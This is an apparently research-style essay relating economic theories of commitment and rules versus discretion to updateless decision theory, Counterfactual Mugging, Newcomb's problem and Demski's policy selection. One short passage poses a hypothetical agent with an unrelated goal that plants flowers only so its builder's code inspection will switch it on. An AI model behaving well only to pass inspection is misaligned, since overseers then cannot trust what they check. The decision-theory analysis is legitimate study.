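In the invented economy, the timeless perspective means zero inflation forever and a loss of 1 in every period. A constant inflation rate of 0.099 gives output of about 0.01 and a loss of 0.990. This gain is small but recurs in every period, so the alternative also does better on average. Woodford's rule doesn't select it because the rule evaluates inflation from the distant past. From there, a little more inflation in any one period raises output in that period and lowers it in the period before, and the two effects cancel after discounting. A steady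 rate, however, gives every period a small net gain in output. Brendon and Ellison prove that a similar defect is general in the problems they study, where the long-run part of a Ramsey plan is worse than some available alternative from the standpoint of every current and future period.

In some models of social insurance, the plan that is best from date zero gradually drives almost everyone's consumption towards zero, because the threat of poverty gives people an incentive early on. Some economists have responded by making the planner more patient, which changes the standard for judging the plan, much as an open-minded agent changes its prior.

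Brendon and Ellison also ask what a government should do if it discovers at date 60 that the economy works differently from how it had thought. It could plan afresh from date 60, but then even a trivial discovery would break its commitment. It could switch to the policy that would have been best from date zero had it known, which they find artificial and perhaps impossible after 60 periods of doing something else. Or it could keep to the old plan, which they think surely undesirable. These are the choices of the updating, open-minded and closed-minded agents, respectively. Macé and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only policies that fit what the agent has already done, but their approach is still artificial.

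Brendon and Ellison propose looking for a policy that is tolerable from every date rather than best from any one date. They reject a policy if some alternative is better from the standpoint of every period from now on, or if it is a wasteful way to keep the government's promises. The remaining policies are undominated, and the government can apply the same test at date 60 as at date zero without referring back to its earlier standpoint.

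An updateless agent can use part of this test by rejecting any policy that does worse than some other policy under every prior it takes seriously. In Chicken, copying the opponent is worth −10*p*, since an ordinary predictor swerves and a stubborn one crashes. Always daring is worth 1 − 11*p*, which is higher for every *p* below 1, so the agent can rule out copying without knowing *p*. But always daring is best at *p* = 0.05 and giving way is best at *p* = 0.30, so the test can't choose between them. The test also can't settle the mugging if the agent counts its beliefs after the toss as a candidate prior, because refusing is better by those beliefs and paying is better by the original prior.

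The test can do more for a government because Brendon and Ellison's periods share one account of how the economy works and differ only in their position in time, while the updateless agent's candidate priors differ about how the world is. The fourth result therefore holds for updateless agents, and it limits them more than it limits savers. A saver who doubts F can collect more records. An agent that doubts its prior can sometimes collect more evidence too, for example by counting stubborn drivers, but it can't learn from any count whether to judge from before or after the coin toss.

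## Being bound and being predicted

Choosing a prior earns an agent nothing in the mugging unless Omega's prediction depends on the policy the agent derives from that prior. By contrast, the illiquid account in the savings model stops the saver's later self from overspending even if only the saver knows about it. The economists' fifth result describes commitments like the account, which work by removing options.

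People also commit themselves in order to change what others do. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the point that this works only if the commitment is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. In Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window meets both conditions, provided the other driver is looking and still has time to swerve.

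An updateless agent's policy need not meet either condition. When Omega asks for $100, the agent has the money and could keep it. *Counterfactual Mugging* says that only the agent's "ritual of cognition" stands between Omega and the money. If the coin lands the other way, Omega never asks, so it has to act on a prediction without seeing the agent decide. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor likewise fills the closed box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses.

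| | Locked savings account | Commitment aimed at a rival | Updateless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options it removes | Early withdrawals | Backing down | None |
| Who has to know | Nobody | The rival | A predictor |
| When the others act | Makes no difference | After the commitment | Before or after the agent's act, or in a branch where the agent never acts |

### How good the predictor has to be

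LessWrong's entry on the mugging stipulates a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, whatever the agent's policy is, and asks for a sum *c* on heads. The two policies are then worth

- paying: 0.5 × (−*c*) + 0.5 × *q* × $1,000
- refusing: 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $1,000

An agent that refuses still collects sometimes, because Omega occasionally mistakes it for one that would pay. Paying is better when *c* is below (2*q* − 1) × $1,000.

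| Omega's accuracy *q* | Most the earlier self would want to pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 55% | $100 |
| 75% | $500 |
| 90% | $800 |
| 100% | $1,000 |

Paying the $100 is therefore worthwhile even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. With Nesov's original prize of $10,000, any accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

A payer's chance of the prize exceeds a refuser's by 2*q* − 1. This difference, *t*, measures how closely Omega's behaviour tracks the agent's policy. A predictor can be accurate without tracking the agent's policy. If 95% of people would pay and Omega predicts that everyone will, it is right 95% of the time but gives the prize to payers and refusers alike. Here *t* is zero, and an agent that knows this should refuse.

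Newcomb's problem shows the same gap between accuracy and tracking. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) supposes that the being fills the closed box first, and that the agent gives probability *p* to the being seeing its choice and changing the contents. A risk-neutral agent should then take only the closed box if *p* is at least the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. The threshold for *t* is the same. In Weber's solution, the being still predicts perfectly when *p* is below the threshold, but it predicts that the agent will take both boxes, so the agent leaves with $1,000. Weber's agent doesn't need to be updateless, because it hopes to influence a being that moves after seeing its choice.

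An updateless agent may still want a commitment device if its predictor is poor. Suppose Omega announces the game before the toss. It can't model the agent's reasoning, but it can read contracts, and on tails it pays only agents that have signed one to pay on heads. Signing raises the value of the game from nothing to $450. The agent needs the contract only as evidence that Omega can see, since it would keep its word anyway. A commitment device that nobody else knew about would still be useless to it.

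### A central bank and a public that forecasts

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, set out the model that Koppl later adapted. A central bank gains when inflation turns out higher than the public expected. Surprise inflation can raise employment, and it shrinks the real value of what the government owes. Barro and Gordon calculate that in 1981 each extra 1% of surprise inflation would have taken about $10 billion off the real value of US public debt. But all inflation is costly, and increasingly so as it rises. If π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation the public expects, the bank's payoff is

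*b*(π − πᵉ) − *a*π²/2.

A bank that takes πᵉ as given sets π = *b*/*a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, with inflation in percentage points, the bank sets 10%.

| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank sets 10% | +50 | −50 |
| Bank sets 0% | 0 | −100 |

In either column, the bank scores 50 more with 10% inflation than with zero. The public understands this and expects 10%, so the bank ends up with −50. A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would get 0. Barro and Gordon's *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981) defines discretion as the subset of rules that guarantee nothing about the government's later behaviour. The discretionary bank therefore has a policy too, and the public can predict it as easily as one set by law.

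*An economic Newcomb problem* (Broome, 1989) calls the theory of rational expectations, which says that people forecast as well as their information allows, a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem. Weber traces the comparison to Roman Frydman and colleagues in 1982. In Weber's description of Broome's example, the government likes an unexpected expansion of the money supply best and a recession least, the same order as in the table. Setting 10% corresponds to taking both boxes, because it is better whatever the other side has already predicted.

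Now suppose that the public's expectation moves by a fraction *t* of any change in the bank's policy, and that the bank can't influence the rest. If *e* stands for the part that stays put, then πᵉ = *t*π + (1 − *t*)*e*, and the bank's payoff becomes

*b*(1 − *t*)(π − *e*) − *a*π²/2.

The best choice is π = *b*(1 − *t*)/*a*. At *t* = 0 this is the discretionary rate, and at *t* = 1 it is the zero rate that a binding rule would impose.

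| Tracking *t* | Inflation the bank chooses | Bank's payoff when the public forecasts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −50 |
| 0.5 | 5% | −12.5 |
| 0.9 | 1% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

In the mugging, more tracking makes no difference until it passes a threshold, because the agent can only pay or refuse. In the inflation model, every increase in tracking lowers inflation a little, and going halfway to full tracking removes three quarters of the loss.

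### What Kydland and Prescott's public already knows

The public in this model forecasts correctly even at *t* = 0, and the bank still inflates. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which started this literature, assumes a public that understands how the government will choose. It argues that even if people can predict policy only partially, a government that does what is best at each moment will generally do worse than one that follows a well-chosen rule.

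In their two-period example, the public makes a decision in the first period, based partly on the policy it expects in the second. By the second period that decision has already been made, so such a government ignores the effect of its policy on it. Ignoring the effect is harmless only if the effect is zero or makes no difference to welfare. This is the cross-branch effect again, except that the policy affects an earlier period instead of another outcome of a coin flip.

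Kydland and Prescott trace the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how their policies, through expectations, affect people's earlier decisions. Economists have looked for such a mechanism in laws and institutions. An updateless central bank would consider this effect because of how it makes decisions, so it could reach zero inflation with no new law and the same well-informed public. The public in Kydland and Prescott's model therefore already acts as the predictor, but the policymaker has no reason to care about having been predicted.

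This works only if a different policy would have led the public to make a different forecast. One public might study this particular bank and expect 10% because it sees that this bank will inflate. Another might expect 10% because it thinks every central bank gives in. Both are right about an ordinary bank. If an updateless bank set zero inflation, the first public would have expected zero, but the second would still have expected 10%, and the bank would get −100 and a recession. Against the second public, the updateless bank should set 10%, as an ordinary bank would.

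Kydland and Prescott say that expectations change at once when a new administration has different priorities, which gives some reason to think that real forecasts track the policymaker. But a government's priorities are easier to track than its reasoning. A public that knew only how much the bank disliked inflation would forecast the same rate whether the bank was updating or updateless.

Their flood-plain example shows what the policy may require. The government would prefer that nobody build in a flood plain, but once houses stand there it will build dams to protect them. People know this, so they build. A law against building would solve the problem by removing the option to build. An updateless government would instead refuse to build the dams. If people forecast the refusal, no houses go up and the refusal harms no one. If some people misjudge the government and build anyway, it has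 to leave them unprotected, and they bear the loss.

### Reputation works by looking back

An ordinary bank can gain some of the benefit of a rule if it deals with the same public repeatedly. In Barro and Gordon's version, if the bank creates surprise inflation, the public expects the discretionary rate for the next period and then trusts the bank again. A bank that discounts the future at all will break a promise of zero inflation, because doing so raises its payoff by 50 now and lowers it by 50 next period.

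A less ambitious promise can survive. If the bank weights next period's payoff by δ, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is

(*b*/*a*) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ),

which is about 0.5% when δ is 0.9 and 3.3% when δ is 0.5. Barro and Gordon describe the outcome as a weighted average of discretion and the ideal rule, closer to the ideal rule for a more patient bank.

Reputation still works only if others see what the agent did and act afterwards. Nesov rules this out by making the deal unique, so the agent never meets Omega again. According to LessWrong's entry, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of the world and often makes such requests. An updating agent could also pay in that case, if refusing today would lose it prizes later, so people's answer is weak evidence about the one-off case.

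Reputation also depends on how well others can observe the agent. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) discusses a model by Atkeson and Kehoe in which a central bank can peg its exchange rate, which everyone can see, or target money growth, which the public has to infer from inflation. Inflation also moves by chance, so a bank that targets money growth sometimes loses its reputation after keeping its promise. A bank that can bind itself picks whichever instrument controls inflation more tightly, but one that can't may prefer the exchange rate even if the peg controls inflation somewhat less tightly.

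An updateless agent facing imperfect predictors has a similar reason to prefer simple policies. Suppose Omega asks for $100 and has 95% accuracy in predicting an agent that always pays. Always paying is then worth $425 by the prior. A subtler policy that saves the agent $20 on some requests, but that Omega predicts with only 80% accuracy, is worth at most $360, because Omega is more likely to mistake the subtle agent for one that refuses.

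### Commitments seen through noise

Schelling's second condition, that the rival reliably learns of the commitment, turned out to be delicate. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) asked what happens when there is a small chance that the rival misreads the first move. Huck and Müller use such a game, modelled on two competing firms. The leader chooses a large or a normal output, and the follower then gives way or stands firm. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

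| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses large output | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses normal output | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move, the leader chooses a large output, the follower cuts its own output, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower does not see the move, a normal output is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower does not cut its output and the leader gets 3.20.

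Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen a large output, it will treat a report of normal output as a mistake and give way. But if the follower gives way whatever the report, the leader does better by choosing a normal output and collecting 6.40. The only stable pair of definite choices is for the leader to choose a normal output and the follower to stand firm. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

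Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this depends on ruling out random choices. Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise also has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses a large output 99% of the time. The follower always gives way after a report of large output, and 49% of the time after a report of normal output. The leader's payoff averages about 4.78, only slightly less than it would be without noise.

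Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 economics students over five rounds. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing the large output rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. As players gained practice, they moved towards the outcome van Damme and Hurkens favoured, although five rounds with students are weak evidence about firms or governments.

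The theoretical results are also mixed. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the more hopeful result by showing that in most games with several leaders and followers, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives a little noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of observing the leader's move removes the value of commitment, unless players are less than fully rational. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value when the follower can choose how precise a report to buy.

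In Bagwell's argument, the leader switches to a normal output while the follower's expectation stays the same, which is how the discretionary bank reasons. An updateless leader would ask what the follower would have expected of a leader with that policy. Suppose the follower predicts the leader's output with accuracy *q*, gives way if it predicts a large one and stands firm otherwise. A large output is then worth 4.80*q* + 1.60(1 − *q*) to the leader and a normal one 3.20*q* + 6.40(1 − *q*), so the large output is better when *q* is above 75%, even if the leader doesn't move first or send a signal.

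However, the problem with observation that takes effort also applies to prediction. Building a good model of another agent takes effort, and a follower that is sure of the leader's policy has no reason to keep checking it. Once the follower gives way out of habit, its behaviour no longer depends on the leader's policy, and the updateless leader should switch to a normal output. The puzzles about Omega avoid this problem because they assume that Omega predicts and do not specify what it gains by doing so.

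The fifth result therefore fails for updateless agents. An updateless policy can work without removing options, and removing them does not by itself influence anyone who can't see that they are gone. Economists' work on promises to other people applies much better, as long as those people's behaviour depends on the policy itself and not just on the agent's situation or past record.

### What holds the later self to the policy

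Accurate prediction explains why the earlier self wants the agent to pay Omega, but not why the agent hands over the money once the coin has landed heads.

Two types of agent in Lotito's review suggest answers. If Omega announces the game before the toss, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse to pay on heads, so the game is worth nothing to it and it would pay up to $450 for a binding contract. A resolute agent sticks to its first evaluation, so it gets the expected $450 without a contract.

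Sophisticated choice has several advantages. The agent always does what it planned, so it can't be accused of inconsistency, and it never has to act against its current judgement. Sophisticated choice is also safer for anyone with limited willpower. In Hammond's drug example, suppose taking the drug and then stopping is worth 10, never starting is worth 0 and addiction is worth −90. Someone who plans to stop should start only if they are more than 90% sure of succeeding, and people who became addicted have often been that sure.

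But a sophisticated agent that could rewrite its own way of choosing before the toss would turn itself into an agent that pays. This is consistent, since it would buy a contract for the same reason, but it means the agent regards its own way of choosing as a handicap whenever it meets a good predictor. Weber reports that the economist Robert Sugden compared Newcomb's problem to the "toxin" puzzle, in which someone earns a large reward for intending now to drink a nonlethal toxin after the reward has arrived. A sophisticated agent can't form the intention because it knows it will have no reason to drink, whereas a resolute agent can form it and then drinks.

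McClennen's resolute agent still differs from an updateless one. Lotito presents resolute choice mainly as a defence of people whose preferences violate expected utility theory. Suppose someone has an 11% chance of getting to choose between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. In the other 89% of cases, they get $1 million without choosing. Most people plan to take the sure million. If they get nothing in those cases instead, most plan to gamble. Once the chance to choose arrives, the two situations are identical, but a resolute person follows their plan, so their choice depends on what they would have received had the chance not arisen.

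This resembles paying Omega, except that nothing in the 89% branch depends on the choice, so the cross-branch effect is zero. An updateless agent that maximizes expected utility would choose the same way in both situations. On heads, a resolute agent would rather keep the $100 but pays because it resolved to. An updateless agent ranks its options only by the prior, which puts paying first, so it has no second evaluation to overrule.

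People don't reliably decide that way, but one proposal gives them a different reason to pay. Nearly everyone agrees that it makes sense to bind oneself before meeting a predictor, so a person could promise now, once and for all, to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. They would then pay Omega out of loyalty to their past self, without having to claim that giving up money for nothing on heads is rational. The proposal relies on the ordinary ability to act on an earlier decision, as when someone gets up early because they decided to the night before.

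The hardest test for such a promise is a case where the predictor has visibly made a mistake. Someone must open one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover their home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box holds a deadly bomb if the predictor expected them to choose the right-hand one, and is otherwise empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. Judged by the prior, a policy of choosing left is better for anyone who would accept that tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning. Yet a person who has made the promise and sees a bomb on the left must still open that box and die. Calling this loyalty makes it easier to understand, but doesn't give them a new reason to value the promise above their life. Many people would break the promise, and a good predictor would expect them to.

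Even a small chance of breaking the promise can matter. Suppose an agent would pay Omega 99% of the time. If Omega gives the prize with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, the agent's expected payoff falls by only 1% from $450. If Omega rewards only agents that are certain to pay, the agent gets nothing on tails and still usually pays on heads. Its expected payoff is then −$49.50, and it would do better to refuse every time. Stokey finds a similar problem for a farsighted government that may be replaced at random by a short-sighted one. If the short-sighted type is likely enough, a simple rule is worth adopting, because it restrains that type a great deal and the farsighted one only a little. An agent that can't be sure all its later selves will pay has the same reason to sign a contract before the coin is tossed.

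## How early to fix the policy

The economists' second result is that an earlier self should leave its later self more options when that self will learn more, and fewer when it is more biased. To use this advice, an agent needs to know what "earlier" and "later" mean. For a saver, they refer to dates, so a saver who decides the day before the boiler breaks knows less than one who decides the day after.

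For an agent that learns by calculating, fixing a policy on an earlier date doesn't always mean choosing it at an earlier selection stage. Suppose Omega asks two agents for $100 on a Friday, in the version of the game that uses a digit of pi, and the digit is even. The first agent fixed its policy in January, but it had already computed the digit by then, so its policy is to refuse. The second agent computed the digit on Monday and has never fixed a policy. When asked, it reruns its reasoning from the start, stops at a point where it didn't yet know the digit, picks the policy that looks best from there, and pays. The first agent chose its policy months before the second, but at a later selection stage, because its choice took the digit into account.

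Most theories of choice have no selection stage. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories assume an agent facing a decision can perform all the relevant computations. The saver in Amador and colleagues' model, for example, waits for news but never has to work anything out. To apply the economists' advice to an agent that is still thinking, someone has to define how much thinking comes before the choice of policy.

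### Early beliefs that choose how to use later ones

Abram Demski gave such a definition in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, the kind of algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues designed for logical uncertainty. It works like a stock market in which every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the algorithm gives the sentence. A slow process proves theorems one after another while simple programs trade the shares. The market qualifies as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

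This requirement makes the algorithm learn to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of about 10%. If shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling for 30 cents, a program could sell one for each distant digit and profit without limit. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that they can say little about how fast the prices improve.

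When Demski's agent has time for *n* steps of thought, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), such as the logarithm of *n*.
2. It considers a list of programs. Each takes the inductor's beliefs after all *n* steps as input and returns an act.
3. It uses the early beliefs to estimate the expected utility of running each program, and picks the best.
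4. It runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, feeds the resulting beliefs to the chosen program, and does what the program returns.

At rare, unpredictable moments the agent runs a randomly chosen program instead. Otherwise it might start out believing that taking $10 rather than $5 leads to disaster, and so always take the $5 and never discover its mistake.

An agent can recognise good programs from its early beliefs, before it has computed a single digit of pi. For the quiz that pays $50, a good program is "answer odd or even, whichever is more likely under the later beliefs". For Omega's game, a good program is "pay, whatever the later beliefs about the digit are". In the economists' terms, the inductor after *f*(*n*) steps is the earlier self, the inductor after *n* steps is the later self, and the choice of program determines how much discretion the later self gets.

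The function *f* sets the selection stage. Two choices of *f* show how much depends on it:

| Rule for *f* | Steps before choosing, if *n* is 1,000,000 | Value of *n* at which the agent gets 1,000 steps before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of *n* | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm of *n* (base 2) | About 20 | About 10^301 |

Suppose the inductor needs 500 steps to predict the digit that Omega uses. An agent with a million steps and the square-root rule already knows the digit when it chooses its program, so it won't pay if the digit is even. With the logarithmic rule, it doesn't know the digit yet, so it chooses a program that pays. The slower *f* grows, the more logical coins the agent handles as its earlier self would want.

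But an agent that chooses after 20 steps has hardly thought about anything else, including which programs are any good. Under the logarithmic rule, it would have to run for more steps than any physical computer could ever take before it could base its choice on even 1,000 of them. Demski calls this a real trade-off. An agent that wants to pay when the coin is easy to compute has to choose its policy while it still takes crazier possibilities seriously.

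Slow growth also just delays the problem. If Omega keeps using a digit that takes 25 steps to predict, the agent with the logarithmic rule pays until *n* reaches about 33.5 million and then stops, much like the agent discussed earlier whose prior lags a year behind its beliefs.

### Each problem has its own deadline

The mugging sets one limit on the selection stage, and other problems in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* set different ones. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can rerun the predictor's whole calculation and find out whether the closed box is full. Once it knows, taking both boxes looks better. The predictor can't simulate every step of the agent's reasoning, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent does better if it chooses its program early enough for the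 predictor to rerun the choice. It picks a program that takes only the closed box, and the predictor sees this and fills the box.

In another case, a gardener builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it some unrelated goal. The gardener inspects the code and switches the agent on only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting sets back the agent's goal less than never existing would, but an agent that already knows it exists has no reason to plant.

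| Problem | Latest stage at which choosing a policy still works |
|---|---|
| Mugging with a digit of pi | Before the agent can predict the digit |
| Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor | While the predictor can still follow the agent's choice of program |
| Planting flowers | Before the agent can tell that it exists |

The last deadline for fixing the policy may pass before the agent begins running. If its first axioms describe the agent itself, or it has sensory data from the start, it can infer its own existence immediately, and no choice of *f* fixes the policy early enough.

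The agent has to choose *f* late enough for its beliefs to be sensible and early enough to meet deadlines it may not know about. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone chooses *f* well, and it gives no guidance on how to do so. He suggests that an agent can look at the same decision from many levels of processing power, and that none of the resulting views is the correct one.

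In the comments, Richard Ngo proposed applying *f* a second time, so that the agent runs the inductor for *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps and uses those beliefs to decide how the beliefs at *f*(*n*) should choose a program. Demski replied that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about what an agent should be updateless about. An agent that goes too far back might hand control to beings that people don't think exist, and one that doesn't go back far enough might miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse.

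Martín Soto thought that Ngo's extra layer could help in particular cases but did not solve the general problem. With the logarithmic rule and a million steps, the inductor at the top of Ngo's arrangement has run for about four steps, so it is less likely to know anything it shouldn't but more likely to choose something silly. Soto argued that an agent whose beliefs are too early has updated on too little, while one that knows things it should be updateless about has updated on too much. No general rule can avoid both unless the agent already knows which facts it wants to use.

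Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, suggested looking for muggings at the beginning and deciding then what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognize a mugging. He also doubted that information can be neatly divided into facts to use and facts to ignore, since an agent may want to react to the same fact differently in different situations.

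Every choice of *f* seems to fail on one problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Demski sketched a proof that the agent would eventually convince itself that crossing is never safe, though he hadn't checked the proof in detail and Paul Christiano doubted it.

### A model of when to stop thinking

In a toy model of how early to commit, an agent will play Omega's game with a digit of pi and can think for *k* units before it fixes its policy. Thinking has two effects.

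First, it improves the policy. After *k* units, the policy is unsound with probability 2^(−*k*), so each unit halves the risk. An unsound policy, such as one that pays anybody who claims to be Omega, loses $450. Second, thinking can reveal the digit. After *k* units the agent has computed it with probability *k*/10. If the policy is sound and the agent hasn't computed the digit, the policy is worth the usual $450. If it has, the game is worth nothing, because Omega works out what the agent would have chosen after computing the opposite digit. The expected value is

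450 × [(1 − 2^(−*k*)) × (1 − *k*/10) − 2^(−*k*)].

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an agent that stumbles on the digit four times less often, with probability *k*/40.

| Units of thought *k* | Chance the policy is unsound | Expected value if the digit comes out with chance *k*/10 | Expected value if the digit comes out with chance *k*/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −$23 | −$6 |
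| 2 | 25% | $158 | $208 |
| 3 | 12.5% | $219 | $308 |
| 4 | 6.3% | **$225** | $352 |
| 5 | 3.1% | $204 | $367 |
| 6 | 1.6% | $170 | **$369** |
| 7 | 0.8% | $130 | $365 |

At the faster rate the agent should stop after four units, and at the slower rate after six.

The economists' trade-off between commitment and flexibility appears here too, and it responds to changes as they would predict. If an unsound policy loses $4,500 instead of $450, further thought is worth more, and at the faster rate the best stopping point moves from four units to six. If instead Omega's game is worth $4,500, the agent has more to lose by learning the digit, and the best stopping point moves from four units to three.

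But a saver can estimate the inputs to the trade-off from spending records. The agent's two probabilities describe how its own reasoning will go, and it has to estimate them with the reasoning it has done so far. If it believes the digit comes out at the slower rate when the faster rate is true, it stops at six units and gets $170 instead of $225. If it makes the opposite mistake and stops at four units when it could safely have gone on to six, it loses less, getting $352 instead of $369.

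The agent could try to find out which rate applies. If it considers the two rates equally likely and stops at four units without investigating, it expects $288. If it could learn the rate without any thought, it would stop at the best time in each case and expect $297. But suppose investigating takes one unit of thought, which doesn't improve the policy but is as likely as any other unit to reveal the digit. The agent's expected value then falls to $271, so it does better not to investigate. Investigating is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a third of a unit.

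To decide whether to start an investigation, the agent also has to estimate how long it will take, and that estimate is another belief about its own reasoning. At some point the agent has to act on an estimate it hasn't checked, so choosing when to stop runs into the same difficulty as choosing a prior.

One of the two numbers is easier to estimate than the other. The agent could learn how quickly it computes digits by timing itself on another constant that nobody will ever bet on. It has no comparable test for whether its policy is unsound. At every stage, its chosen policy looks best by its current beliefs, because it used those beliefs to choose the policy. An agent with bad early beliefs would probably also underestimate how bad they are, and so fix its policy too soon.

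### Choosing facts instead of a date

The model also simplifies by having the agent choose a single number. Soto points out that an agent deciding what to be updateless about faces a much larger choice, because it has to decide, for every fact, whether its actions may depend on that fact.

Suppose an agent will play Omega's game and will also get an investment offer that is good only if a certain mathematical proof is valid. Omega's game is worth $450 if the agent's reply doesn't depend on the digit. Knowing whether the proof is valid is worth $200. The agent happens to compute the digit before checking the proof.

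| Facts the agent's acts depend on | Omega's game | Investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $450 | $0 | $450 |
| The digit only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The digit and the proof | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| The proof only | $450 | $200 | $650 |

An agent that can only choose when to stop learning can achieve any of the first three rows. The last row is the best, but the agent can't achieve it by stopping earlier or later.

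Two facts give three stopping points and four sets of facts to ignore, while 20 facts give 21 stopping points and 1,048,576 sets. Ignoring both the digit and the proof is more updateless than ignoring only the digit, but ignoring only the digit is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the proof. Mathematicians call an ordering like this a lattice. It has a top, a bottom and many routes between them, and asking how early to fix the policy considers only one of those routes.

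Economists began with a similar difficulty, because the sets of options that an earlier self might leave open also can't all be ranked by size. Some contain others, and some are not comparable. The results about caps reduce the choice of a set to the choice of one number, but only when actions lie on a single scale, and facts have no such scale. Nobody has shown that the best set of facts to ignore is, for example, everything an agent would learn after a certain amount of thinking.

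The agent can't list the facts either, because there are infinitely many and it hasn't thought of most of them. In Soto's account, it can instead adopt a program that accepts or rejects each fact as it comes up. The program could be a crude rule, such as "reject anything that mentions a digit of pi", or it could run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each fact to judge whether the fact is safe to use. The crude rule's decisions are easy to foresee but will often be wrong. The copy will judge better, but the agent can't tell in advance which facts it will accept, and it has to learn each fact to vet it. This starts a regress, because Soto's objection to learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use also applies to the copy.

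Even comparing two of these programs teaches the agent something, because it has to calculate how each one behaves. At every moment the agent can either think longer about the programs or adopt one, and it cannot make that choice without having thought about it. Soto came to doubt that a more refined formal theory would help much. He thought agents would do better to look for rough patterns, such as areas of mathematics where new discoveries have usually been safe to use.

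The economists' second result therefore shows which way an updateless agent should adjust its thinking time, but not how to calculate the best amount. The agent should think longer before fixing its policy when more thought would improve the policy a great deal, and less when thinking puts a large cross-branch effect at risk. The economists can calculate the best amount of discretion because they know the size of the bias and the spread of the shocks, and because under their conditions the answer is a single number. An updateless agent has to guess the corresponding quantities from beliefs that may be poor, and it lacks the theorem that would reduce its choice to one number.

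### Updating on everything the agent can calculate

The simplest solution is the earlier proposal to be updateless about observations but to update on every calculation. Such an agent needs neither *f* nor a list of facts to ignore. The commenter who proposed it thought that if the agent did face games with a digit of pi, it could often commit by other means, for example by building another agent to play on its behalf. Soto replied that the agent would have to do this before it had thought much about anything, so it might commit to something bad.

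Suppose, in the model above, that Omega's game with a digit of pi comes up only with probability *p*, while an unsound policy loses $450 whether or not the game comes up. An agent that keeps thinking can make its risk of an unsound policy as small as it likes but gets nothing from Omega, so its expected value is close to zero. If *p* is 10%, the best an agent can do by fixing its policy early is to stop thinking after six units, which is worth only about $11. If *p* is below about 2%, every stopping point loses money on average, so updating on calculations is the better policy, even by the standard of the agent's earliest self. The case for the proposal therefore depends largely on how common such games are, which is what the commenter and Soto disagreed about.

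The proposal also needs a clear line between calculating and observing. Another commenter counted as calculation whatever unlimited computing power could settle. That includes each digit of pi, which has only one possible value, but not how a coin landed, since both results are consistent with everything the agent knows. Soto granted for the sake of argument that all powerful agents would draw the line in the same place, but doubted that they would all give up the possible gains from being updateless about logic. An agent has more reason to update on calculations if other agents do too.

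### Facts that are safe to learn

Instead of updating on every calculation, an agent could assume that few facts are harmful to learn. Soto reads Diffractor's work on limited updateless agents this way. Diffractor's agent first learns which world it is in, then plans for the situations it might face there, taking cross-branch effects into account. This works if the learning doesn't do too much harm along the way, just as trial-and-error learning methods usually need to assume that no single error is fatal.

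*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, precisely identifies one class of facts that an agent can safely learn before choosing its policy. Omega's prediction depends on a hypothetical version of events in which the coin landed the other way. The post proves that learning a fact that stays the same in that version never makes the agent worse off on average. The proof is the standard argument that free information can't hurt, applied to choosing a policy instead of an act.

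In the example that goes with the proof, Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1 and the agent would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. Suppose each value of the second bit is equally likely. Without looking, the agent should pay, and expects

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

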